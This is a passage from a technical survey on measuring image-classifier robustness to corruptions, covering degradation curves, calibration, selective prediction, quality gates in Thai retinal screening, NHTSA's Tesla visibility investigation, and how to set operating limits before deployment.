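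The worst-case drop needs a list of conditions that might really occur, because one unrealistic condition can determine the score. On MMBench, most of the largest losses came from strong upsampling and elastic distortion, so the score is little guide to the effect of fog. The severe-failure rate depends on how many harmless conditions the list includes. Adding 133 of them would halve the rate without changing the model. The cut-off for severe failure is also relative to clean accuracy, so a model with lower clean accuracy reaches it after losing fewer points.

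Benign@Low is sensitive to chance, since a few answers can decide whether a loss exceeds one point.

A method may lower the average error while leaving one severe failure in place, as *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) notes. The paper treats the mCE as a score for comparing models, not as a measure of the worst scenario. Brandt and colleagues report averages alongside their crossing score because a smooth average can hide an early collapse under one fault.

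### Profiles and full curves

Swingler proposes publishing *degradation profiles*, which plot three quantities against severity: accuracy, the average probability given to the correct label, and that label's average rank among the 1,000 classes. The last two can reveal lost evidence while accuracy is still flat. They require labels and the model's full output, so they can't be calculated for a system that reports only its top answer.

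Summary scores can also mislead. The average rank depends heavily on a few very bad answers. Swingler counts first place as rank 0, so if the correct label comes first on 95 images and has rank 400 on five, the average is 20. Probabilities are hard to compare between models because some networks are more overconfident than others, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich left them out of a related score for prediction stability. When Swingler averages profiles over all 14 kinds of degradation, level 10 combines ten lines drawn across an image with ten rounds of blurring, which have little in common.

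The argument for publishing whole curves comes mainly from research on attacks. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, plot the share of images for which some change of size at most $\varepsilon$ leads to a wrong answer:

$$r(\varepsilon)=\mathbb P\big(\exists\,x':\ \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon,\ f(x')\ne y\big)$$

This curve can only rise, because a larger budget includes every smaller change, whereas accuracy under corruption can recover as severity increases. Testing at a single point is a problem in both cases. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) demonstrates this problem for attacks, using four ways of training a CIFAR-10 network to resist them. The table shows the error in percent when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 1, 4 or 8 grey levels out of 255.

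| Training method | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 38 | 68 | 92 |
| MMR + AT | 42 | 63 | 84 |
| KW | 43 | 57 | 73 |
| MMR-UNIV | 54 | 74 | 91 |

AT is best at the smallest budget and worst at the largest. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset on which one classifier is better at every budget on the first list and another is better at every budget on the second. A ranking based on a fixed handful of budgets can therefore reverse at other budgets. Risse and colleagues checked 22 recent papers on attacks and found that 12 reported results for only one budget.

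Ordinary corruptions raise the same problem. A would rank first in a test at levels 1 to 3, but B would rank first at levels 4 and 5. Real classifiers also change rank, as they did on CNS-Bench when the style changes became stronger.

Even a full curve depends on how the tester measures the size of the change. Göpfert and colleagues construct an example in which every point lies at the same straight-line distance from a curved decision boundary, so all the points fail at once. If distance instead means the largest change in any one coordinate, the same points fail at several different distances. Changing the measure can therefore alter the curve's shape as well as rescale its axis.

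Curves for attacks also take a lot of computation, since the tester has to search for the smallest harmful change to every image. Corruptions require much less. Testing 15 corruptions at 20 severities on 50,000 images takes 15 million classifications, four times as many as ImageNet-C.

The main drawback for readers is the number of plots. Fifteen curves for each of 50 classifiers make 750 curves, and an author can easily show only the few that favour a new method.

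### When a single score is enough

A standard score makes that kind of selection harder because its formula is fixed in advance. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted ImageNet-C to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". A score also ranks any number of models, even when their curves cross and don't show which classifier is better.

An average is also less noisy than its parts. With 1,500 test images, the standard error of A's accuracy is between 0.8 and 1.3 points at the individual levels. The standard error of the five-level average would be about 0.5 points if the errors at different levels were independent. Testers usually reuse the same images, so the reduction is smaller, but the standard error can't exceed 1.1 points. And with an average, nobody has to invent an acceptance threshold when the future use is unknown.

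These advantages help when narrowing a thousand models down to ten, or when checking whether a training method helps across many corruptions. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* uses the mCE as the target for a program that predicts a network's robustness from its weights, a task for which one number per network is convenient. Saxena and colleagues recommend the mCE for ranking models and tail scores for judging deployment risk.

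A single score can also be useful to a particular user if it weights each condition by how often it occurs, as in the first calculation for A and B. The score then gives the expected number of errors but not when they happen, and errors under corruption tend to cluster. With the first set of frequencies, A is right 76.7% of the time overall, but during an hour at level 5 it would be wrong on 88% of images. Choosing an operating limit therefore requires the full curve.

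### What a published curve should state

- **The corruption:** the function, the software version, the image size and the parameter value at each level.
- **The distortion strength at each level, by more than one metric:** for one simulated camera fault, wrongly set black levels, Becker and colleagues found that level 2 was slightly milder than level 1 by PSNR but stronger by SSIM and LPIPS.
- **How the tester chose the levels:** even after calibration, level 5 of the sensor faults in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* was often harsher than level 5 of ImageNet-C.
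- **The results:** accuracy on clean images and at every level, with the number of images and the uncertainty.
- **The classifier's exposure:** whether it trained on the corruption, and whether it adapts during the test.
- **Any processing:** smoothing, interpolation or removal of images, and for a normalised score, the reference model and its errors.
- **Thresholds not reached:** "above 70% through level 5, the highest tested", not a blank or an infinite value.
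- **Human recognition:** the level at which people can no longer identify the object, if anyone has measured it.

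## Whether confidence scores and image checks warn in time

Published robustness curves come from tests where the severity of the corruption and the right answers are known. In the field neither is available, so to avoid acting on bad answers, a system must detect from the images and its own outputs that accuracy is about to drop or has already dropped. It can use the classifier's confidence, a detector of unfamiliar inputs or a separate check of image quality.

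The warning also has to leave time to act. The invented classifier that watches a road at dusk has an accuracy of 80 − 150σ percent. If the lowest acceptable accuracy is 50%, the classifier reaches it at σ = 0.20. Since σ doubles every ten minutes, an alarm at σ = 0.16 would come about three minutes earlier. A car leaving a tunnel into low sun might cross the same range in under a second, so the same alarm would be nearly useless there.

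### Calibration

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers given at 90% confidence, 90 should be correct. If only 70 are, the classifier is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). A tester sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, compares each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

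$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 70% of them are right, while the other 400 have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

A classifier's mean confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its expected calibration error (ECE), because ECE averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, whereas gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall difference. If the ECE stayed at 0.03 in fog, an operator could use the mean confidence on unlabeled foggy images to estimate accuracy to within 3 percentage points.

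A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that is right on 12% of heavily blurred images and gives every answer a confidence of 0.12 has an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the correct 12%. A network whose output has become nearly constant may be close to this state.

### Confidence under increasing corruption

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the standard early comparison, tested many methods of estimating uncertainty on data progressively further from the training data, including corrupted images. Calibration generally got worse along with accuracy. Correcting a network's confidence on clean data did not solve the problem, but deep ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, performed comparatively well.

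The flat-boundary example shows how a classifier can stay confident as it gets worse. Two equally common classes lie on opposite sides of the boundary, each at distance $d$, and in normal conditions the noise has $\sigma=d/2$. For an image at position $x$, measured from the boundary, the correct confidence is then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-8|x|/d}}$$

Suppose the classifier has learned this formula and keeps using it as the noise grows.

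| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d/2$ | 97.7 | 97.7 | 0 |
| $d$ | 84.1 | 95.8 | 0.12 |
| $2d$ | 69.1 | 97.0 | 0.28 |
| $4d$ | 59.9 | 98.3 | 0.38 |

Accuracy falls by 38 points, yet mean confidence ends slightly higher than it began. Strong noise moves many images far from the boundary, often to the wrong side. In normal conditions, an image that far from it would almost certainly belong to the class on that side, so the formula gives it high confidence.

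Confidence can also fall before accuracy does. In the earlier example of 100 pictures that each lost 0.10 of probability per step, mean confidence had fallen from 0.95 to 0.55 before the first wrong answer. Whether this happens depends partly on the corruption. Confidence should fall if the corruption weakens the evidence for every class, but it may not move if the corruption creates evidence for a wrong class.

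Current models vary in the same way. *CRS-Bench* (2026) tests encoders for medical images and measures how well they rank cases, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a healthy one. On ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs, the encoders MedGemma and MedSigLIP still ranked corrupted cases well, but their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094. For LLaVA-Med on APTOS, a set of retinal photographs, ECE rose by 0.128 on average and 0.418 at worst. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, no rise exceeded 0.038.

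Across 43 combinations of encoder and dataset, the declines in ranking performance and calibration had a correlation of 0.63, so one explains only about 40% of the variation in the other. Testing only how well a model ranks corrupted cases can therefore miss a large calibration failure.

ECE rose much less in *COD10K-C*, which tested programs that outline camouflaged animals. The ECE of SINet-v2 rose from 0.024 on clean images to 0.039 under corruption, and that of RobustCODLite, which has a component for estimating uncertainty, rose from 0.029 to 0.035. SINet-v2 was better calibrated on clean images but worse under corruption, so a developer can't choose between them on clean calibration alone. These figures don't carry over to a classifier that gives one answer per image, because outlining programs label every pixel and much of the background is probably easy to label.

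### Declining uncertain images

In *selective prediction*, the system answers only when its confidence $g(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise passes the image to a person or another system. Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb P\big(g(x)\ge\tau\big),\qquad \text{selective error}=\mathbb P\big(f(x)\ne y\mid g(x)\ge\tau\big)$$

Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both the share of images the classifier answers and its error rate on those images. In the flat-boundary example with noise of $\sigma=d$, the error rate is 16% when the classifier answers every image. It falls to 5% when the classifier answers only the 57% of images it is most confident about, and to 0.35% when it answers only the top 7%.

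The difficulty is choosing $\tau$ before the noise arrives. In normal conditions a threshold of 0.95 works very well, but the same threshold fails as the noise grows:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Images answered (%) | Errors among the answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $d/2$ | 90 | 0.3 |
| $d$ | 82 | 10 |
| $2d$ | 87 | 28 |
| $4d$ | 93 | 39 |

Under the strongest noise, the system answers more images than in normal conditions and gets 39% of those answers wrong. To restore the original error rate at $\sigma=d$, the operator would have to raise the confidence threshold to about 99.9999998%, which nobody would choose based on clean images.

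Confidence can also fall without any loss of accuracy. Suppose the camera loses contrast, so that every image stays on the same side of the decision boundary but ends up a quarter as far from it. The answers don't change, and 97.7% of them are still right. But only 17% reach a confidence of 0.95, so the system now declines most of its correct answers.

*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports a test of clean-image thresholds on ImageNet-C. Its system lists the classes that pass the threshold, and an empty list means it has in effect declined the image. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

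| Corruption and level | Empty lists (%) | Non-empty lists that include the right class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 3 | 6 | 90 |
| Brightness, 5 | 10 | 83 |
| Contrast, 3 | 17 | 72 |
| Defocus blur, 3 | 27 | 68 |
| Contrast, 5 | 76 | 22 |

The system declines more images as conditions get worse by returning empty lists, so an operator who counted those lists would see a warning. At contrast level 5 the warning is clear, because three quarters of the lists are empty. The remaining answers are still not safe, since 78% of those lists lack the right class. The warning is much weaker at brightness level 5, where only one list in ten is empty and one in six of the others lacks the right class.

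CLIP's lists, by contrast, grew to well over a hundred classes under heavy noise. The rule for building the list may explain the difference. When evidence is weak, a system that includes only classes reaching a fixed score returns an empty list, while one that adds classes until their combined probability is high enough returns a long list. A monitor that flags only long lists would miss a system that returns empty ones.

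One remedy is to recalibrate the model, for example with *temperature scaling*, which divides all class scores by one number $T$ before the softmax. $T$ is fitted on held-out images. *CRS-Bench* found that this and three similar methods reduced ECE by 54 to 77% on its main tests, with almost no effect on AUROC. For DINOv2 on the retinal photographs, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.034.

However, the right $T$ changes with the corruption. In the flat-boundary example it is 1 in normal conditions, 4 at $\sigma=d$ and 16 at $\sigma=2d$, so correcting the confidence would require knowing the noise level first. With two classes, dividing the scores by $T$ also keeps the images in the same order of confidence, so the selective error at any given coverage would not change.

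*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) confirms that recalibration alone is not enough for real networks with many classes. It compares selective classifiers with an ideal one that rejects all its wrong answers before any correct ones. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but did not narrow the gap to the ideal. Deep ensembles and self-adaptive training, which mixes a network's own predictions into its training labels, narrowed the gap because they were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

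The paper also builds corrupted CIFAR-10 test sets, each of which mixes all 15 corruptions at one severity level. A single result for each set could hide differences between corruptions, such as good rejection in fog but poor rejection under noise.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far an image lies from the training data, usually by its *features*, the numbers that the network computes just before its class scores. Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed a common version in 2018. The developer records the average features $\mu_k$ of each class and the matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary together within a class. For a new image with features $h$, the detector computes the distance to the nearest class,

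$$D^2=\min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k),$$

and raises an alarm above a limit that, say, only 5% of clean images exceed.

Such a detector can raise an alarm well before accuracy drops, because it adds up small changes across many features. If a network has 512 normally distributed features, $D^2$ for clean images averages about 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so about 5% of clean images exceed a limit of 565. A corruption that shifts every feature by a third of its usual spread pushes about half the images over that limit. Averaging $D^2$ over 100 images from the same camera would reveal a shift of only a tenth of the usual spread.

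But $D^2$ doesn't measure whether the shift affects the predicted class. In the flat-boundary example, an image can move any distance parallel to the boundary and keep its class. A new camera with slightly warmer colours might therefore set off constant alarms without causing any errors, and users would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The detector can also miss errors. If blur removes the markings that distinguish two bird species, the features of one may look like ordinary features of the other. The detector can miss a shrinking signal too, like the one Kang and colleagues measured. If all 512 features move halfway towards their class average, $D^2$ falls from about 512 to 128, and a detector that flags only large distances rates the image as more normal than a typical clean one. Adding a lower limit would catch this case. A classifier that re-estimates its normalisation averages pulls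 the shifted features back towards their usual values, which may hide the corruption from any detector that reads them afterwards.

Researchers disagree about when a detector should flag a corrupted image. OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark from 2023, includes a "full-spectrum" test that treats corrupted images of known classes as familiar, so a detector loses points for flagging them because of fog. That is reasonable if the classifier copes with the fog, but it may be wrong for an operator worried about a steep drop in accuracy.

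### Checking image quality

An image-quality check assesses the picture without classifying the object in it. It might measure sharpness or brightness, or use a network trained on people's quality ratings. It gives a warning when quality falls below its threshold, which has no fixed relation to the severity at which a particular classifier fails.

Even if a check could measure PSNR in the field, a minimum of 20 dB would accept the level 5 JPEG images and reject the level 5 images with masked patches. DCBM classifies only 24% of those JPEG images correctly, compared with 47% of the masked ones.

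Accuracy can also fall while the picture still looks good. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* calibrated level 1 of its sensor faults to a PSNR near 25 dB and a high structural similarity before testing any classifier, yet dead pixels at that level lowered DCBM's accuracy by 12 points. Ford and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which saving noisy images as JPEGs lowered a network's accuracy from 57% to 10%, even though people could hardly see the change. A check trained on human quality ratings is unlikely to catch such a change.

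Becker and colleagues found that the same severity level can mean very different distortion strengths from one corruption to another, so a developer would have to compare the check's alarms with the classifier's errors separately for each one.

A trained image-quality check learns the judgements of the people who labelled its training images. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* describes such a check for photographs of the retina taken without dilating the pupil. Two eye specialists labelled each training image as gradable or not, and required the whole optic disc to be visible because of its medical importance. The check therefore predicts whether a specialist could use the picture. A separate classifier might still fail on pictures that pass the check, or correctly classify some that the check rejects.

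### A quality gate in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the practical consequences of such a gate in eleven Thai clinics. Nurses photographed patients' retinas, and Google's deep-learning system screened the images for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject photographs below a quality threshold.

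In the clinics that Beede and colleagues observed, nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for people who couldn't take time off work or had no car. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and they were frustrated when the system rejected a scan that seemed to them to show no disease.

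The image-quality gate lowered the risk of wrong diagnoses by reducing the share of images the system graded, known as coverage in selective prediction, and some of the burden fell on patients. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study in Thailand's national screening programme, found that its system was 94.7% accurate for vision-threatening retinopathy. The system referred 31.5% of 7,651 patients, but that total combines referrals for disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many came from image quality alone.

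A rejected image may still be gradable. In *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, one human grader called 105 images ungradable, and another considered 46 of them good enough to grade. Patients whose images are rejected may also have disease. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first images were ungradable. At their next screening, 10.0% had retinopathy and 28.4% still had no usable image. Some of the disease may have developed between screenings, but a system that dropped such patients without alerting anyone would miss cases.

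Taking better photographs may help more than improving the classifier. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, 31.0% of 700 patients had at least one ungradable eye when doctors used a handheld camera without dilating the pupils. After dilation, 11.4% did.

The Thai rejection rate doesn't show where the classifier's accuracy would have dropped. To measure that, researchers would have to run it on the rejected photographs too and compare its answers with a specialist's examination. The gate was too strict if most of the answers on rejected photographs were right, and too lenient if accuracy was already low on photographs that barely passed.

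### Tesla's warning in reduced visibility

In Thailand, the gate stopped the system too often for many nurses. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating the opposite problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system that needs human supervision. The software's degradation detector should recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver.

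NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crash reports. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that a later update to the detector might have affected three of the nine.

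NHTSA estimates that the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, and it is examining six more incidents that may be related. It has not established that the detector is defective.

The agency is still asking for information close to what a tester would measure. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes before it disengages. The agency also requests the detector's thresholds and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases.

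The agency is also asking whether changes Tesla made to reduce false braking caused the system to miss more real hazards. A more tolerant threshold would reduce unnecessary alarms but could also delay necessary ones. Another question is why Tesla changed one degradation alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, since a timely alert doesn't help if the driver doesn't notice it.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for all or part of eight questions, including those on crash data, driver alerts and false braking.

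The crashes are evidence that a warning can come too late to help, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. NHTSA looked for crashes, so its list leaves out every drive on which the detector worked or the driver took over in time. Tesla also told the agency that it could not identify all relevant crashes uniformly because of limits in its data, so the count may be too low.

The crashes don't give a robustness curve for an image classifier either. Full Self-Driving also has to locate and track objects, plan a path and rely on a driver to intervene, and a failure at any of these stages can cause a collision. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system can classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with visibility range or fog density where Tesla has them. Comparing those figures with the times of the alerts would show whether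 the warning comes before recognition fails.

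## Setting an operating limit before deployment

An alarm for bad conditions is useful only if someone has already decided how severe they must be to trigger it. An *operating limit* is the highest severity at which a classifier may act on its own. An invented example shows how to set one.

A camera above a recycling line classifies plastic packaging, and air jets push each item into a container. As the lamps dim with age, the camera amplifies the picture to compensate, which slowly raises the noise σ. If the classifier isn't allowed to act, a person sorts the items by hand.

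### An acceptance threshold from the cost of errors

Let $C_e$ be the cost of a wrongly sorted item, $C_m$ the cost of sorting one by hand, and $e$ the share of items that people get wrong. The classifier is worth using while its errors cost no more than the alternative:

$$(1-A)\,C_e\;\le\;C_m+e\,C_e \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad A\;\ge\;h=1-e-\frac{C_m}{C_e}$$

If hand sorting costs 8 cents an item and people get 2% of items wrong, the acceptance threshold $h$ is 90% when an error costs €1 and 97.2% when an error costs €10.

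The formula assumes that people do equally well in all conditions. That is reasonable here because the sorters handle the item itself. But a doctor who reviews the same blurred photograph as the classifier will also make more mistakes as the blur gets worse. The formula would then lower the threshold, although it may be better to take another photograph.

It also treats all errors as equally serious. Suppose 0.5% of the items are lithium batteries, which can start a fire. A classifier that misses every battery loses only half a percentage point of accuracy, so batteries need their own threshold.

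### Which conditions to test, and on what scale

The next step is to list the conditions the camera will operate in. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) did this with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of machine-vision hazards from the light source to the observer. They kept 954 of its 1,470 entries, excluding those that a change to a single image can't represent, such as changes over time. Of the 50 image transformations in two software collections, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. Hazards that software can't imitate have to be tested with real photographs.

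The list should also include how often each condition occurs, since that determines the expected accuracy, as it did for classifiers A and B.

The operator has to be able to measure severity on the chosen scale during use. On the recycling line, the camera could photograph a plain grey plate at the edge of the belt. The spread of pixel values on the plate measures σ, whereas PSNR would need a clean original of the image.

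The tester should check that the meter and the test software agree. If the software adds noise with a σ of 0.12 but the camera smooths its pictures before saving them, the plate may show 0.08 for the same light level. A limit taken from the test would then be too high.

### Test density near a steep drop

Suppose the classifier is 95% accurate at σ = 0.10 and 60% accurate at σ = 0.20. Linear interpolation gives 77.5% at 0.15, but very different curves fit the same two measurements:

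| Shape between the two tests | Accuracy at σ = 0.15 | Accuracy crosses 90% near |
|---|---|---|
| Steep drop just after 0.10 | 61% | 0.10 |
| Straight line | 77.5% | 0.114 |
| Plateau, then a steep drop just before 0.20 | 94% | 0.19 |

These two tests alone support a limit of at most 0.10, before any safety margin. An operator who trusts the straight line and sets the limit at 0.114 could be running a classifier that is right only 61% of the time.

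Testing the midpoint between the two points, then repeatedly halving whichever interval contains the crossing, narrows the range efficiently. If the classifier scores 72% at 0.15, 94% at 0.125 and 86% at 0.1375, the crossing lies between 0.125 and 0.1375. An evenly spaced grid would need seven extra tests instead of three to locate it as precisely.

Halving relies on accuracy falling steadily. If accuracy dips and recovers, as it can under glass blur, the search may miss the dip. Testing a few milder severities takes little extra work and may catch it.

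### How many images each test needs

A measured accuracy of exactly 90% doesn't show that the true accuracy is at least 90%, because the test images may have been slightly easier than usual. To support the claim with 95% one-sided confidence, the measured accuracy on $n$ independent images must be at least about

$$h+1.645\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}}$$

For 500 images this comes to about 92%. The exact numbers, from the binomial distribution, are:

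| Test images | Correct answers needed | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 96.0% |
| 500 | 462 | 92.4% |
| 2,000 | 1,823 | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 9,050 | 90.5% |

Small tests also reject good classifiers. On a 500-image test, a classifier with a true accuracy of 92% fails about 60% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 94% fails about 6% of the time.

Testing at many severities makes it more likely that the classifier will pass at one of them by luck. To avoid this, the tester can use one set of images to find roughly where accuracy falls below 90%, then test on a fresh set, starting at a mild severity and increasing it until the first failure. The chance of approving any tested severity where true accuracy is below 90% is then at most 5%, because the classifier would first have to pass by luck at the mildest such severity tested.

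These numbers assume that the images are independent, but consecutive frames from one camera are correlated. Suppose 500 foggy frames come from ten mornings, 50 from each, and errors on the same morning have a correlation of 0.1. The frames give about as much information as $500/(1+49\times0.1)$, or 85, independent images, and the required accuracy rises to about 95%. Adding frames from twenty more mornings would help much more than adding a thousand frames from the same ten.

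### The safety margin and what happens beyond the limit

Suppose the fresh test confirms at least 90% accuracy at σ = 0.125. The limit still has to be lower, because the meter isn't perfect. Let $s_h$ be the highest confirmed severity, $b$ the amount by which the meter typically reads too low, $\tau$ the standard deviation of its random errors, $r$ the rate at which severity can rise and $t$ the time needed to hand over. A reasonable operating limit is

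$$L=s_h-b-1.645\,\tau-r\,t$$

On the recycling line the lamps fade over months, so $rt$ is negligible. If the meter has no bias and a $\tau$ of 0.01, the limit is 0.125 − 0.0165, which rounds down to 0.108. When the true noise reaches 0.125, about 95% of readings will be above this limit. A less precise meter, with a $\tau$ of 0.02, would lower the limit to 0.092. Averaging several readings reduces random error but not bias.

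Sudden changes need a separate check. If one of ten lamps fails, the light falls by a tenth and σ rises by about 5%, from 0.108 to 0.114. That uses up about a third of the margin, but the classifier is still within the confirmed range.

An error in measuring σ matters more when accuracy falls steeply. Two classifiers might both fall to 90% accuracy at σ = 0.125, with one losing 1 point per further 0.01 of σ and the other losing 8. If the meter reads 0.125 when the true value is 0.145, the first is still 88% accurate but the second only 74%. For the steeper curve, an operator might require 99% confidence instead of 95%, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.33 and lowers the limit to about 0.101.

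The operator also has to decide in advance what happens above the limit. Here all items go to the sorters, and the belt slows down so they can keep up. Automatic sorting should resume only once the reading has fallen well below the limit, say to 0.10, or the system will switch back and forth. The fallback has to work in practice. In the Thai clinics, it meant sending patients to another hospital on another day, and some could not go.

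An operating limit on noise does not protect against a smeared lens. Confidence scores and image checks have weaknesses, but they may catch some conditions that nobody listed.

### Searching six distortions at once

Halving an interval works for one corruption, but with several at once, the acceptable conditions form a region, and testing a full grid quickly takes a lot of computation. *Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion* (first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025) uses an adaptive search instead. The search covers combinations of six distortions: zoom, rotation of up to 90 degrees, horizontal and vertical shifts, brightness, and rain. A combination counts as *reliable* if the classifier's accuracy under it is at least $h$, which the researchers set at 85% for CIFAR-10.

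The search uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar accuracies. From the settings tested so far, it calculates an expected accuracy $\mu(c)$ and an uncertainty $u(c)$ for every untested setting $c$. The next test is the setting with the highest value of

$$q(c)=\beta\,u(c)+\mu(c)-h$$

This favours settings that look reliable and settings about which little is known. The weight $\beta$ grows slowly with the number of tests, reaching about 22 by the 600th. After each test, the model updates its estimates.

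On CIFAR-10, the search found 130 reliable settings in 600 tries, compared with 27 for random choice. On a separate grid of 4,096 combinations, only 212 were reliable, partly because the ranges include extremes such as images turned on their side.

The method searches for reliable settings, but setting a limit requires finding the boundary between reliable and unreliable ones. Replacing $\mu(c)-h$ with $-|\mu(c)-h|$ would direct more tests to that boundary. The method's smoothness assumption is also least safe near a steep drop. Given 95% accuracy at severity 0.10 and 60% at 0.20, a model that assumes slow changes will predict values close to the straight line between those two points.

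The researchers used the 600 results to train a second program that predicts whether an untested setting is reliable. Its F1 score on CIFAR-10 was 0.76. If false positives and false negatives are equally common, about a quarter of the settings it labels reliable are below the threshold. That is accurate enough for choosing which settings to test next, but not for approving a setting without testing it.

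The measured accuracies may also be too high. The CIFAR-100 classifier was 93.4% accurate on 5,000 undistorted images, exactly a tenth of the dataset's training set, which suggests that it had trained on them.

### Single classes and combined corruptions

A setting can pass on average accuracy even if the classifier fails on a whole class. Showing that each class reaches 90% accuracy takes many more images. With ten equally common classes, a 500-image test has only 50 images per class, and the classifier must get at least 49 of them right to support the claim for that class with 95% confidence.

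Testing two corruptions separately doesn't show how accurate the classifier is when they occur together. Suppose dim lamps and an overheated sensor each add noise with a σ of 0.10, and the classifier is 95% accurate under either one alone. If the two sources are independent, their variances add, so together they produce a σ of 0.14, where accuracy is below 86%. Measurements from the grey plate would show this increase because they include noise from both sources, but a meter that measured only the lamps' brightness would not detect the noise from the sensor.

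Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, point out that fog and vibration can affect a car's camera at the same time. They built 69 test sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images each. One is clean, and most of the others combine salt-and-pepper noise with either Gaussian noise or rotation, in both orders. Order can matter because rotating a noisy image blends neighbouring pixels and softens the noise, while noise added after the rotation stays sharp.

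They also trained networks on some of these corruptions. AlexNet's average accuracy over the 69 sets improved. ResNet-50's accuracy varied less from one set to another but was lower on average. Each training set had only 500 images, so the results may not hold for networks trained on ordinary amounts of data.

Testing every combination of corruptions is impractical. ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions at five levels each, which makes 75 test conditions, but pairing the corruptions at all levels gives 2,625, or twice that if order counts. It makes more sense to start with pairs that share a cause, such as darkness and noise, or rain and blur from drops on the lens.

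### Should a classifier tolerate whatever people tolerate?

Hu and colleagues propose a standard based on human perception rather than costs. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the classifier's either. To find out what people tolerate, they showed pictures to about 2,000 online participants for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each one showed a car. They tested eight transformations, using 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each. Five people judged every picture, which gave 80,000 answers.

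The scale was visual change, the same 0-to-1 measure that Shen and colleagues later used. For each transformation, Hu and colleagues looked for the point at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals:

| Transformation | Tolerated visual change, ImageNet | Tolerated visual change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
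| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |

The ranges differ so much between the two collections that a developer can't reuse them for a different kind of image. The ranges also shrink as the number of participants grows, because smaller losses become statistically significant.

Within the range, a classifier must be at least as accurate on the altered images as on the originals, and it must give the same answer for both versions of an image about as often as it does when the change is tiny. The second requirement can be checked without labels, so a classifier that is consistently wrong can meet it.

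None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this result is less serious than it sounds. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08% under Gaussian noise. The published standard deviation of the difference was 0.61 points, so the network would have needed an impossible 100.5% accuracy on the noisy images to pass.

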